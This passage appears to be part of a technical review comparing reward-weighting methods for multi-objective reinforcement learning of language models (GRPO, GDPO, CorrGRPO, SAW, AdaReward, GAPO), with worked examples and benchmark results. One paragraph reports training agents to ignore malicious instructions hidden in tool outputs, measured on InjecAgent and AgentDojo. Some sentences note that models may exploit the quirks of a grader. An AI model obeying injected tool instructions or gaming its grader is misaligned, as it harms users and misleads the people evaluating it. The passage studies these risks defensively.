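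Liu and colleagues objected that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. For example, two responses might each be scored on two pass/fail tests. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, their total rewards are 0 and 1, and their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size). If the second response passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages don't change. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so passing two tests counts for more than passing one.

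Another example from Liu and colleagues is less convincing. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each has a total of 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. The advantages computed separately for each reward are non-zero, but those for the second reward are the negatives of those for the first, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

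In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They first trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and no outputs had the correct format. One possible reason is that the division amplifies the format reward on prompts where all responses are equally correct. Without the division, the wider correctness scale may dominate the whole batch.

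The mathematics experiments used one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult American competition. In the "conditional" version, a response earns the length reward only if it is correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
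| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures with either reward, but with the plain reward both methods were less accurate than the untrained model. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier benchmarks. For example, with the same model and the plain reward, it scored 94.1% on MATH and GDPO scored 93.9%.

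Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on length. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the objectives, since the model learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps with every method. The previous section suggests another reason. If shortening answers barely reduces accuracy on most prompts, the same short answers earn the highest total reward under a wide range of weights. With the conditional reward, however, lowering the weight steadily increased the number of long responses.

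These results compare whole training recipes, so other effects of the change could contribute to the gain. *Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of normalising the rewards before or after adding them. It trains a Qwen2.5 model on one reward that includes formatting and another that measures the model's certainty about its own output. Both versions used the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds, and their advantages had the same overall spread. Accuracy stayed near its peak throughout training when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and drifted down when they were added first.

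### GDPO as a form of adaptive weighting

GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which is the same as multiplying the reward's weight by 1/std(r_k). The effective weight on the original score for objective k is therefore w_k/std(r_k), which changes from group to group even though w_k is fixed.

In a large group with pass rates of 0.50 and 0.95 on two rewards, GDPO multiplies the first reward's weight by about 2 and the second's by about 4.6. When the first reward's pass rate reaches 0.99, its multiplier rises to about 10. Under GRPO, a reward's influence fades as the model masters it, and GDPO compensates by raising that reward's weight.

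This can be harmful if the remaining variation is noise. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and all eight are well formatted except one of the correct ones. GRPO gives that response the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.77. GDPO, before its batch step, gives it −1.65 and the wrong answers −0.62. A developer who cares a lot about format may want this. But if the format checker has made a mistake, GDPO's strongest push in the group is against a correct answer.

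Small variations in a continuous score can have the same effect. In an example from *SAW*, GDPO turns deviations of 0.05 in a nearly saturated reward into normalised scores of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward that the model is still learning. This reverses the ranking of two responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for GRPO with one reward, a lower bound on the gradient noise is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. GDPO applies the same normalisation to each reward separately, so any of them can have this problem.

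Dividing by the standard deviation also has benefits. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply the gradient changes for that prompt, so the division adapts the step size to the prompt. In its experiments on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, normalisation helped most in the middle of training, when the variance was moderate. Late in training the benefit stopped growing, partly because the model's accuracy on easier prompts had reached its maximum. These experiments concern the size of the update and do not show that several objectives should have equal influence.

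How much influence a saturated reward keeps under GDPO depends on the size of the group. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that a nearly saturated objective can keep substantial influence when its rewards still vary within groups. For a pass/fail reward, a group of G responses contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. If both rewards are independent and each has the same pass rate on every prompt, this gives the following average shares over a batch:

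| Pass rates | GRPO, large groups | GDPO, large groups | GDPO, groups of 64 | GDPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.95 | 84% and 16% | 50% and 50% | 51% and 49% | 75% and 25% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 17% and 83% | 50% and 50% | 33% and 67% | 19% and 81% |

With groups of eight, GDPO still moves most of the influence away from the first objective once the model has mastered it, because 92% of groups contain no failure on it. The few groups with a failure get a very strong signal. A continuous score, such as a reward model's, varies in almost every group, so it keeps its full share of the influence even when the differences are trivial. Several adaptive rules, including *SAW*, add another set of weights on top of GDPO to correct this.

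### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines how the rewards vary together. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its terms, including each term's own variance. GRPO's denominator is the square root of this sum, so the advantages shrink when the rewards rise and fall together. But a reward with a large scale can outweigh this effect. In an example with three rewards, two are almost perfectly correlated, yet the third accounts for 91% of the sum because its scores are more spread out.

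CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale:

A = (R − mean R) / √(sum of ρ_lm over all pairs l and m)

Here ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m, which is 1 when l = m. The sum leaves out rewards that do not vary in the group. If a developer includes the same reward twice, the numerator and denominator both double, so the advantage is the same as with one copy.

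The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so every advantage within a group changes by the same positive factor. Hu and colleagues prove that, leaving aside any KL penalty, this changes the size of the group's contribution to the gradient but not its direction. CorrGRPO therefore does not change the effective weights within a group. In their example, the third reward has an effective weight of 93% under either method.

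CorrGRPO does change how much each prompt counts. For the prompt with four wrong answers, one of them correctly formatted, a format weight of 0.01 gives the well-formatted response an advantage of 0.0075, compared with 1.73 in GRPO, so a small weight has a small effect. The overall scale of the rewards also matters in CorrGRPO. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the advantages by ten, which makes the reward count for more against any KL penalty, whereas in GRPO the factor cancels.

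Hu and colleagues tested the method on programming, tool use and resistance to attacks on agents. For programming, they used a weighted sum of seven rewards, with weights ranging from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing all tests. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters. "Pass rate" is the share of 228 test problems for which the program passed every test. The average also includes three other programming benchmarks.

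| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 14.9% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 24.1% |
| Average over four benchmarks | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| Programs that run without errors | 80.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 80.7% |

CorrGRPO produced passing programs for about 19 more problems than GRPO, a large gain, but it lost GRPO's improvement in programs that run without errors. The tool-use results are weaker evidence. The share of fully correct calls rose from 63.4% to 67.6% for one 7-billion-parameter model, but the test split had only 80 examples, so the difference is about three examples.

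In the agent experiments, the model had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the outputs of its tools. On the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 6.2% of the time after training with CorrGRPO and 13.5% after training with GRPO. On AgentDojo, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for Qwen3-8B.

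Because the effective weights within each group stay the same, the gains must come from how strongly the method updates on different prompts and from the different responses the model then produces. The main comparisons include GRPO and, for programming, GDPO, but not GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. That variant also lets prompts with a wider spread of rewards count for more, so without it the comparisons can't establish how much the correlation term itself contributes. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO raised the pass rate from 16.2% to 17.1% but lowered the four-benchmark average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

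### What a static baseline has to specify

Static weights of (1, 1) are not enough to describe a baseline, because a reward's influence also depends on its range. With these weights, the first objective has an effective weight of 84% if its scores are 0 and 1, but 99.5% if they are −3 and 3. To interpret a claim that a method beats this baseline, a reader needs each reward's weight, its range, and any constant by which the developer rescaled it.

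Researchers must also report whether the baseline normalises rewards before or after adding them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the TRL library sets this separately from the weights, and that a developer chooses GDPO with the option "normalize_then_sum". If one run uses that option and another adds first, the same weights have different effects. No fixed weights can make the two runs equivalent throughout training, because the rewards' standard deviations keep changing.

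A fixed weight's influence also depends on which responses supply the mean and standard deviation. The training framework in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* pools every step of every attempt at a task, so four attempts of up to 50 steps give up to 200 scores instead of four. Group size matters in GDPO for a similar reason, since a nearly saturated pass/fail reward is more likely to vary within a larger group.

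With these details, readers can calculate each objective's effective weight from the logged scores and track how it changes during training. A fair test of an adaptive rule would compare it with a baseline that already tries to balance the reward scales, such as the fixed rescaling that Ichihara and colleagues used. Otherwise, the rule may outperform the baseline only because it corrects poorly chosen scales.

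## How can weights follow the statistics of the rewards?

The scores that a trainer collects at every step show roughly which objectives the model has mastered. The adaptive rules that need the least computation use the mean or spread of each reward to shift weight toward the objectives that seem to need more work. They add little training time because the trainer has to compute the scores anyway. The rule in *SAW*, for example, made each training step less than 3% longer. A schedule is simpler still, because the developer plans it before the run and it doesn't depend on the scores.

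### Schedules

Schedules are useful for length penalties, which can do harm early in training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a length penalty under GRPO tends to make accuracy collapse abruptly as responses get shorter, often early in the run. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If 5% of responses are correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Rewards in those groups differ only by length, so the division gives shorter responses a large advantage however small the penalty's weight is.

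A warm-up schedule avoids this by training on correctness alone at first and adding the penalty later, when most groups contain some correct answers. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from the phone maker vivo, instead describes a length penalty that weakens as training proceeds. The rate also depends on the length of the response, so that the penalty does not fade too quickly. The penalty applies only to correct responses, so a group of wrong answers does not train the model to write less.

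A schedule can also alternate. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a method called Toggle. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, Toggle switches between phases where the model must solve problems within a task-dependent token budget and phases where it can reason at greater length.

With any schedule, the developer has to guess when the model will be ready for the change. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge other models' answers. It mastered the required format after about 50 steps, while it was still learning to reach correct verdicts. In the tool-calling experiment in *SAW*, correctness levelled off first, after 25 to 30 steps, and the format score stayed near zero until then. A schedule that suited one of these runs would have put the weight on the wrong objective in the other.

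GRPO-λ, a method covered in the same survey, bases the length penalty on measured accuracy instead of a time schedule. It ranks the prompts by the share of correct responses in each group and applies the penalty only to the top fraction λ, so the model learns to be brief on prompts it can already solve.

### SAW: spread divided by the mean

SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting) extends this idea to any set of rewards. At each step, it computes the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of every reward over the whole batch. Their ratio is the coefficient of variation, and each objective's weight is its share of the total:

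CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + … + CV_K)

With GRPO, the trainer multiplies the raw rewards by these weights before adding them up, while with GDPO it normalises each reward separately and multiplies the resulting advantages by the weights. The developer can also multiply the weights by fixed priorities. The weights depend only on the current batch.

*SAW* illustrates the problem it addresses with four responses. The first objective is nearly saturated, and its scores differ by only 0.03 either way. On the second, the model has just begun to succeed, and only the first response scores anything. These scores fit the description:

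| Response | First objective | Second objective | GRPO advantage, equal weights | GRPO advantage, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, the first response's gain on the new skill and its loss on the old one cancel out, and the second response scores higher. The two objectives' coefficients of variation are about 0.02 and 1.73, so SAW puts almost 99% of the weight on the second objective, and the first response then scores higher.

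This is an improvement only if the small differences on the first objective are noise and the 0.04 is real progress. If the 0.04 were a grading error, SAW would multiply it by a weight 79 times as large as the other objective's. The formula gives the same weights in both cases because it uses only the size of the spread relative to the mean, not its cause.

For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the mean is p, so

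CV = √((1 − p)/p)

This is 4.36 at a pass rate of 0.05, 1 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.95. Two objectives with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95 therefore get 95% and 5% of the weight. Their variances are equal, so fixed equal weights would give them the same influence on a GRPO update. Under SAW, the harder objective's effective weight is 99.7% if the two vary independently, because effective weights depend on the squares of the assigned weights.

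Adding a constant to a reward also changes the statistic. Suppose two pass/fail rewards both have a pass rate of 0.5, but one gives 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1. Its mean is 1.5 instead of 0.5, so its coefficient of variation falls from 1 to 0.33 and its weight from 50% to 25%. Under fixed weights, the added constant has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, makes sense only for a positive mean, so a reward that can be zero or negative must be shifted first. SAW subtracts the lowest possible score, so a correctness reward from −3 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 6. This shift can change the order of the coefficients across objectives, although *SAW* asserts that it preserves the order. If correctness averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, its coefficient is 0.5 before the shift and 0.2 after it. A format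 reward with a 95% pass rate has a coefficient of 0.23, so it ranks below correctness before the shift and above it afterward. The paper's limitations section does acknowledge that an offset compresses the values, especially for rewards with large negative minimums.

The tool-calling experiment used these two kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With SAW, the smaller model's format score rose sharply once correctness levelled off, and reached its plateau earlier than under plain GRPO. The next table gives overall accuracy on BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions.

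| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | SAW | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% | +0.98 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% | +0.20 |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% | +0.08 |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% | +1.04 |

SAW scored higher each time, but two of the gains are tiny. Each figure averages four evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between them. With equal weights, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.27 points on the smaller model and lost to it by 0.69 on the larger one, so differences of about a point may not be reliable. SAW's largest gain also came with a slight fall on multi-turn tasks, from 4.25% to 4.12%.

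The gains were clearer in summarisation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a Gemini model scored each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. On 256 test posts, SAW raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65 under GRPO. Under GDPO, it raised quality from 9.10 to 9.35 and conciseness from 9.70 to 9.72. The same Gemini model, with the same instructions, provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so a summary that exploited its quirks would have scored well in both training and testing.

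### Saturation-aware reweighting: distance from the maximum

Wang and colleagues use the mean alone. They place each objective's batch average on a scale from its lowest possible score to its highest, which gives a saturation s between 0 and 1. They then multiply the developer's weight by a power of the remaining distance:

adjusted weight = w_k (1 − s_k)^γ

The adjusted weights apply to GDPO's normalised advantages. An exponent γ of 0 gives ordinary GDPO, and larger exponents take more weight away from nearly saturated objectives. Because the rule measures distance within a stated range, adding a constant to a reward and to both its bounds has no effect, but the developer has to know the bounds.

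In the previous section's group of eight responses, GDPO discouraged a badly formatted correct answer more strongly than the wrong ones, because it gave that answer −2.65 for format and only +1 for correctness. If the whole batch looks like this group, saturation is 0.875 for format and 0.5 for correctness. With γ at 0.75, the multipliers are 0.21 and 0.59, and the correct answer's total becomes +0.04, compared with −0.52 for the wrong answers.

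Wang and colleagues derive the exponent at which such a reversal occurs. Let χ be the ratio of the two weighted advantages in GDPO, with the more saturated objective's on top and ignoring signs. Then

γ* = ln χ / ln[(1 − s of the less saturated objective) / (1 − s of the more saturated one)]

In the example, this is ln 2.65 / ln 4, or about 0.70. The result applies to one response's advantage, and the model's overall update does not necessarily reverse.

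The rule can damage an objective that the model has already mastered. To first order, an update changes objective a in proportion to its weight times the squared length of its gradient, plus the effects of the other objectives. If those effects work against a, a smaller weight on a makes it more likely to get worse overall. The rule does not prevent this, which matters most if the mastered objective is safety.

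For pass/fail rewards, the saturation-aware rule and SAW are closely related. SAW with GRPO multiplies a response's deviation from the mean by σ/μ. That deviation is σ times the normalised advantage, so the advantage is multiplied by σ²/μ in total. For a pass rate p, this equals p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. If every prompt has the same pass rate, this is exactly the saturation-aware rule with γ = 1. With GDPO, SAW's multiplier is √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as successes become rarer, whereas 1 − s never exceeds 1.

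Wang and colleagues compared the two rules by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 1,024 tokens and falls to 0 at 2,048. They used the GDPO version of SAW. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks, shown with its standard deviation across training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Training runs |
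|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 | – |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 | 3 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 | 3 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 | 2 |

GDPO shortened the responses most but lost about five points of accuracy. Both adaptive rules kept accuracy close to the untrained model's while cutting length by more than 60%. The 2.5-point difference between them is small given how much the results varied and that one rule had only two runs and the other three. The gap was more consistent on problems from the same collection as the training data, with three runs each. Correctness there was 0.533 for the saturation-aware rule and 0.510 for SAW, with standard deviations below 0.01 and nearly equal length rewards.

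It is less clear whether the gain over GDPO comes from adapting the weights. Increasing γ from 0.25 to 1 raised correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899, so the exponent controls how much length compliance the developer gives up for accuracy. A fixed weight might do the same. At the final average scores for γ = 0.75, the rule gives length about a quarter as much weight as correctness. Wang and colleagues do not report the natural control, GDPO with fixed weights of 1 for correctness and 0.25 for length. In the original GDPO experiments, 0.25 was the only length weight below 1 that clearly changed how often the model exceeded its length limit under the plain length reward.

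Their other experiments support the same conclusion, but with only one training run per setting. With Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, the saturation-aware rule was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, and more of its responses exceeded the length limit in 10 of them. The largest gain was on AIME24, where a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 16.5%. In programming, the rule passed more test cases than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed more often on three of the four.

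A sweep with the 3-billion-parameter model suggests that the exact value of the exponent γ matters little between 0.25 and 1 for that model. Average accuracy over the five mathematics benchmarks was between 27.5% and 28.0% for the four values tested in that range, compared with 26.4% when γ was 0.

### AdaReward: distance from a target

Qian and colleagues let the developer choose what score is good enough for each reward. Their model imitates a panel of judges who compare two answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. Four rewards measure whether the verdict is correct (target 0.95), whether the discussion is good (0.85), whether holding or skipping a discussion helped (0.85), and whether the text has the right format (0.99).

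The rule, AdaReward, updates the weights every five training steps:

1. Subtract the batch's average reward from the target to get the gap δ.
2. Multiply the current weight by 1 + 0.5δ if the reward is below its target, or by 1 + 0.1δ if it is above. In the second case δ is negative, so the weight falls.
3. Clip the result to set limits, which are 3 to 10 for the verdict and 1 to 4 for the others.
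4. Set the new weight to 30% of the old weight plus 70% of the clipped result.

Suppose the verdict reward averages 0.75 and has a weight of 5. The gap is 0.2, so step 2 gives 5.5 and step 4 gives 5.35. If the average doesn't improve, the weight grows by another 7% at the next update, and after 50 training steps it is 9.8, close to its ceiling. AdaReward therefore accumulates past gaps, while SAW and the saturation-aware rule would keep the weights constant in this situation.

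With the settings Qian and colleagues use, the rule barely lowers an objective's weight once the model has mastered it, although they present it as doing so. If the model's format is always perfect, the gap is −0.01 and the format weight falls by 0.07% per update. After 500 training steps, a weight of 2 would still be 1.86. Format does lose influence relative to the other objectives, but almost entirely because their weights rise.

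The ceilings allow each weight to double at most, from 5 to 10 for the verdict and from 2 to 4 for the discussion. If both rewards stay below their targets for long enough, both weights reach their ceilings and return to the original ratio of 5 to 2. GDPO's final normalisation over the batch removes the common factor of two, so the verdict then has the same influence relative to discussion quality as at the start.

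The main evidence for AdaReward is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. It compares fixed and adaptive weights in a judge built on Qwen3-14B, measuring accuracy on two benchmarks for judges.

| Benchmark and algorithm | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, GRPO | 87.45% | 89.98% |
| RewardBench, GDPO | 89.74% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench, GRPO | 83.98% | 85.64% |
| RM-Bench, GDPO | 84.98% | 87.54% |

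Adaptive weights added 1.6 to 2.6 points in each comparison. These gains are larger than SAW's on tool calling and appear with both algorithms. However, the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs, and its figures for the loss from fixing the weights under GDPO are inconsistent: 1.73 and 2.30 points in the text, but 1.59 and 2.56 implied by the table. It also tests only one fixed setting for each algorithm. Format is the one reward that saturates early, so the weights probably shift towards the other three, and a fixed setting with a lower format weight might capture much of the benefit.

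In GDPO, if a reward stops varying altogether, its advantages are zero, and the normalisation over the batch scales up the advantages from the other rewards. Qian and colleagues are therefore not quite right, in the case of GDPO, to argue that under fixed weights a saturated reward's contribution vanishes but its weight cannot pass to harder objectives.

### When the signs mislead

The table compares the effective weights that the rules give to two independent pass/fail rewards, assuming large groups and the same pass rate on every prompt. It omits AdaReward because AdaReward's weights depend on the history of the run.

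| Pass rates | GRPO, fixed equal weights | SAW with GRPO | SAW with GDPO | Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.95 | 84% and 16% | 99% and 1% | 95% and 5% | 97% and 3% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 17% and 83% | 4% and 96% | 16% and 84% | 8% and 92% |
| 0.01 and 0.50 | 4% and 96% | 80% and 20% | 99% and 1% | 74% and 26% |

In the first two rows, fixed weights already favour the objective with more left to learn, and the adaptive rules mostly strengthen this. The rules reverse the balance only in the last row, where the model almost never succeeds at one objective.

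Extra weight on a hard objective helps only if there are successes to learn from. With groups of four, as in the experiments on SAW and saturation-aware reweighting, a pass rate of 1% leaves 96% of groups with no successes, and these groups provide no signal for that objective at any weight. Under SAW with GDPO, the hard objective would still have an average effective weight of 82% over the batch, all of it from the remaining 4% of groups. If some of those successes are lucky guesses or grading errors, the model learns mostly from them. The saturation-aware rule is more conservative because it never raises a weight above the developer's setting. AdaReward would raise the weight by about a third at each update until it reached the ceiling.

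Random grader errors that average out leave the mean unchanged, so they hardly affect the saturation-aware rule or AdaReward. They affect SAW little when the mean is high but much more when it is low. An error with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.06 at a mean of 0.9 and 0.5 at a mean of 0.1. A grader that is consistently too harsh lowers the mean, which does affect the saturation-aware rule and AdaReward. If the grader never awards more than 0.8, a perfect model still appears to have a fifth of the range to cover under the saturation-aware rule, and AdaReward keeps raising the weight.

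Wang and colleagues tested a mixture of both faults by setting the length reward to zero for randomly chosen responses, which lowers its mean and usually raises its spread. With 10% of responses affected, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness. With 30% affected, the saturation-aware rule lost 2.1 points at γ = 0.75, SAW lost 2.3 and GDPO lost 5.9. DVAO, another adaptive rule based on the rewards' variances, lost 10.2 points, which was about its entire gain from training. Each figure comes from a single run. SAW and the saturation-aware rule would overestimate how much the model still has to learn about length here, but they started from a much lower length weight than GDPO did.

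Wang and colleagues warn that a reward can also stay below its upper bound because the model cannot get any closer. In some of their experiments, the length reward is 1 − (length/4,000)², so a 1,000-token solution scores 0.94 and only an empty response could score 1. Similarly, if a model solves 60% of the training problems and cannot solve the rest, correctness keeps half of its nominal weight at γ = 0.75 for as long as training continues, and SAW's coefficient stays at 0.82. Neither rule depends on whether the average reward is still rising, so neither distinguishes an objective that has stalled from one that the model is learning slowly.

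## How can weights follow the gradients or the Pareto front?

The rules in the previous section use each reward's scores separately, so they can't detect whether training on one objective harms another. The objectives' gradients contain this information. If the gradients for accuracy and brevity point in similar directions, one update can improve both, and if they point in opposite directions, most updates improve one and harm the other. Several methods compute weights from the gradients or from a substitute that takes less compute. Another method measures whether the latest model extends the Pareto front found so far.

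### Minimum-norm weighting

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct a direction that improves every objective at once, provided that one exists. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two objectives. A small step of size ε in direction d changes objective i by about ε gᵢ·d, so d improves both objectives if both dot products are positive. The method considers every weighted average of the gradients,

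d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1

and picks the shortest, which is why we call it minimum-norm weighting. The squared length of d is a quadratic function of α:

‖d‖² = ‖g₂‖² − 2α g₂·(g₂ − g₁) + α²‖g₁ − g₂‖²

Its derivative is zero at

α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) gives this solution, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For more than two objectives, it uses an iterative solver that applies the same formula at each step.

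We can see why the shortest average helps both objectives by drawing g₁ and g₂ as arrows from the origin. The possible values of d form the line segment between their tips, and the shortest d ends at the point on this segment closest to the origin. If that point lies between the tips, d is perpendicular to the segment, so d·g₁ and d·g₂ both equal ‖d‖², which is positive unless d is zero. If the closest point is one of the tips, d is the shorter gradient, and the other objective improves at least as fast.

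For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4, so the objectives conflict. The formula gives α = 6/20 = 0.3 and d = (0.2, 0.4), and a step of size ε raises each objective by 0.2ε. Equal weights give d = (1, 0), which raises the first objective by 3ε and lowers the second by ε. Only weights on g₁ between about 0.29 and 0.33 improve both.

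Minimum-norm weighting therefore protects the second objective, but its total gain is 0.4ε, compared with 2ε for equal weights. A developer who cares about the sum of the two scores would prefer equal weights here. Minimum-norm weighting suits a developer who won't accept even a temporary loss on either objective.

### What "Pareto stationary" guarantees

When the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every objective to first order, and the model is Pareto stationary. Désidéri proved that the method converges to such a point. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but Sener and Koltun point out that the converse does not always hold.

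If a language model writes the same response to a prompt nearly every time, its policy gradient on that prompt is nearly zero for every objective, because the samples contain almost no alternatives to learn from. A model that has collapsed onto a single bad response for each prompt is therefore almost exactly Pareto stationary.

Fixed weights also guarantee convergence to a Pareto-stationary point. A run with fixed positive weights stops improving when w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K = 0, which is the definition of Pareto stationarity once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Convergence to such a point is therefore no reason to prefer adaptive weights. Unlike fixed weights, minimum-norm weighting also keeps every objective from getting worse during training, given exact gradients and small steps.

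The method also gives the developer no control over the final trade-off, which depends on the starting point. In Désidéri's 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, the method was only the first phase of a design process. It improved all criteria together until the design reached the Pareto set, and designers could then continue with a competitive phase.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer only has noisy estimates of the gradients, computed from samples. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* contains convergence proofs for a version that works with random estimates, but any single step can still harm an objective if the estimates are wrong.

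A more serious problem for language models is that the method favours short gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular, the formula simplifies to

α = ‖g₂‖² / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

so each objective's weight is inversely proportional to the squared length of its gradient. Suppose the model is still learning accuracy, with a gradient of length 1, and has nearly mastered format, with a gradient of length 0.1. Minimum-norm weighting then puts 99% of the weight on format. The rules in the previous section would do the opposite. If the format gradient reaches exactly zero, training stops altogether, however inaccurate the model still is.

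Scaling up a reward also reduces its influence on the update, which is the opposite of the usual effect. Multiplying a reward by 10 makes its gradient ten times as long. If the gradients are perpendicular, this cuts the reward's weight relative to the other objective's about a hundredfold, so its relative contribution to the update falls to a tenth.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, identified the bias towards short gradients and proposed GAPO to correct it. Before solving the minimum-norm problem, GAPO divides each gradient by a power of its own length:

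rescaled gᵢ = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖^p, with p = 1 or 2

Li and colleagues prove that each objective then improves in proportion to ‖gᵢ‖^p, as long as every weight is strictly between 0 and 1. All objectives improve, but those with longer gradients, which presumably have more left to learn, improve faster.

The next table shows the share of weight each method puts on the original g₁, and the first-order changes for a step of length 1, when g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 1).

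| Method | Weight on g₁ | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| Minimum norm | 0.30 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 0.31 | +0.73 | +0.32 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 0.32 | +1.00 | +0.20 |

With two objectives, both versions have simple interpretations that Li and colleagues don't mention. When p is 1, the rescaled gradients have the same length, so the closest point to the origin is halfway between them, and GAPO can just add them without solving a minimum-norm problem. When p is 2 and the gradients are perpendicular, the minimum-norm weights cancel the rescaling, so the update points along g₁ + g₂, as it would with fixed equal weights. With p = 2, the direction therefore differs from that of an equal-weight sum only when the objectives help or hinder each other.

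Li and colleagues used PPO to train Mistral-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to be both helpful and harmless. The scores below are on that dataset's test prompts. "Fast RL" is an earlier method that also adapts the reward weights during training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
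| Minimum norm | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO beat plain minimum-norm weighting on both objectives, and did so again on a second dataset, HH-RLHF. The same two reward models supplied the training signal and the scores, so the scores could partly reflect responses that exploit those models. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, with 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 again did well on both and clearly beat the version with p = 2.

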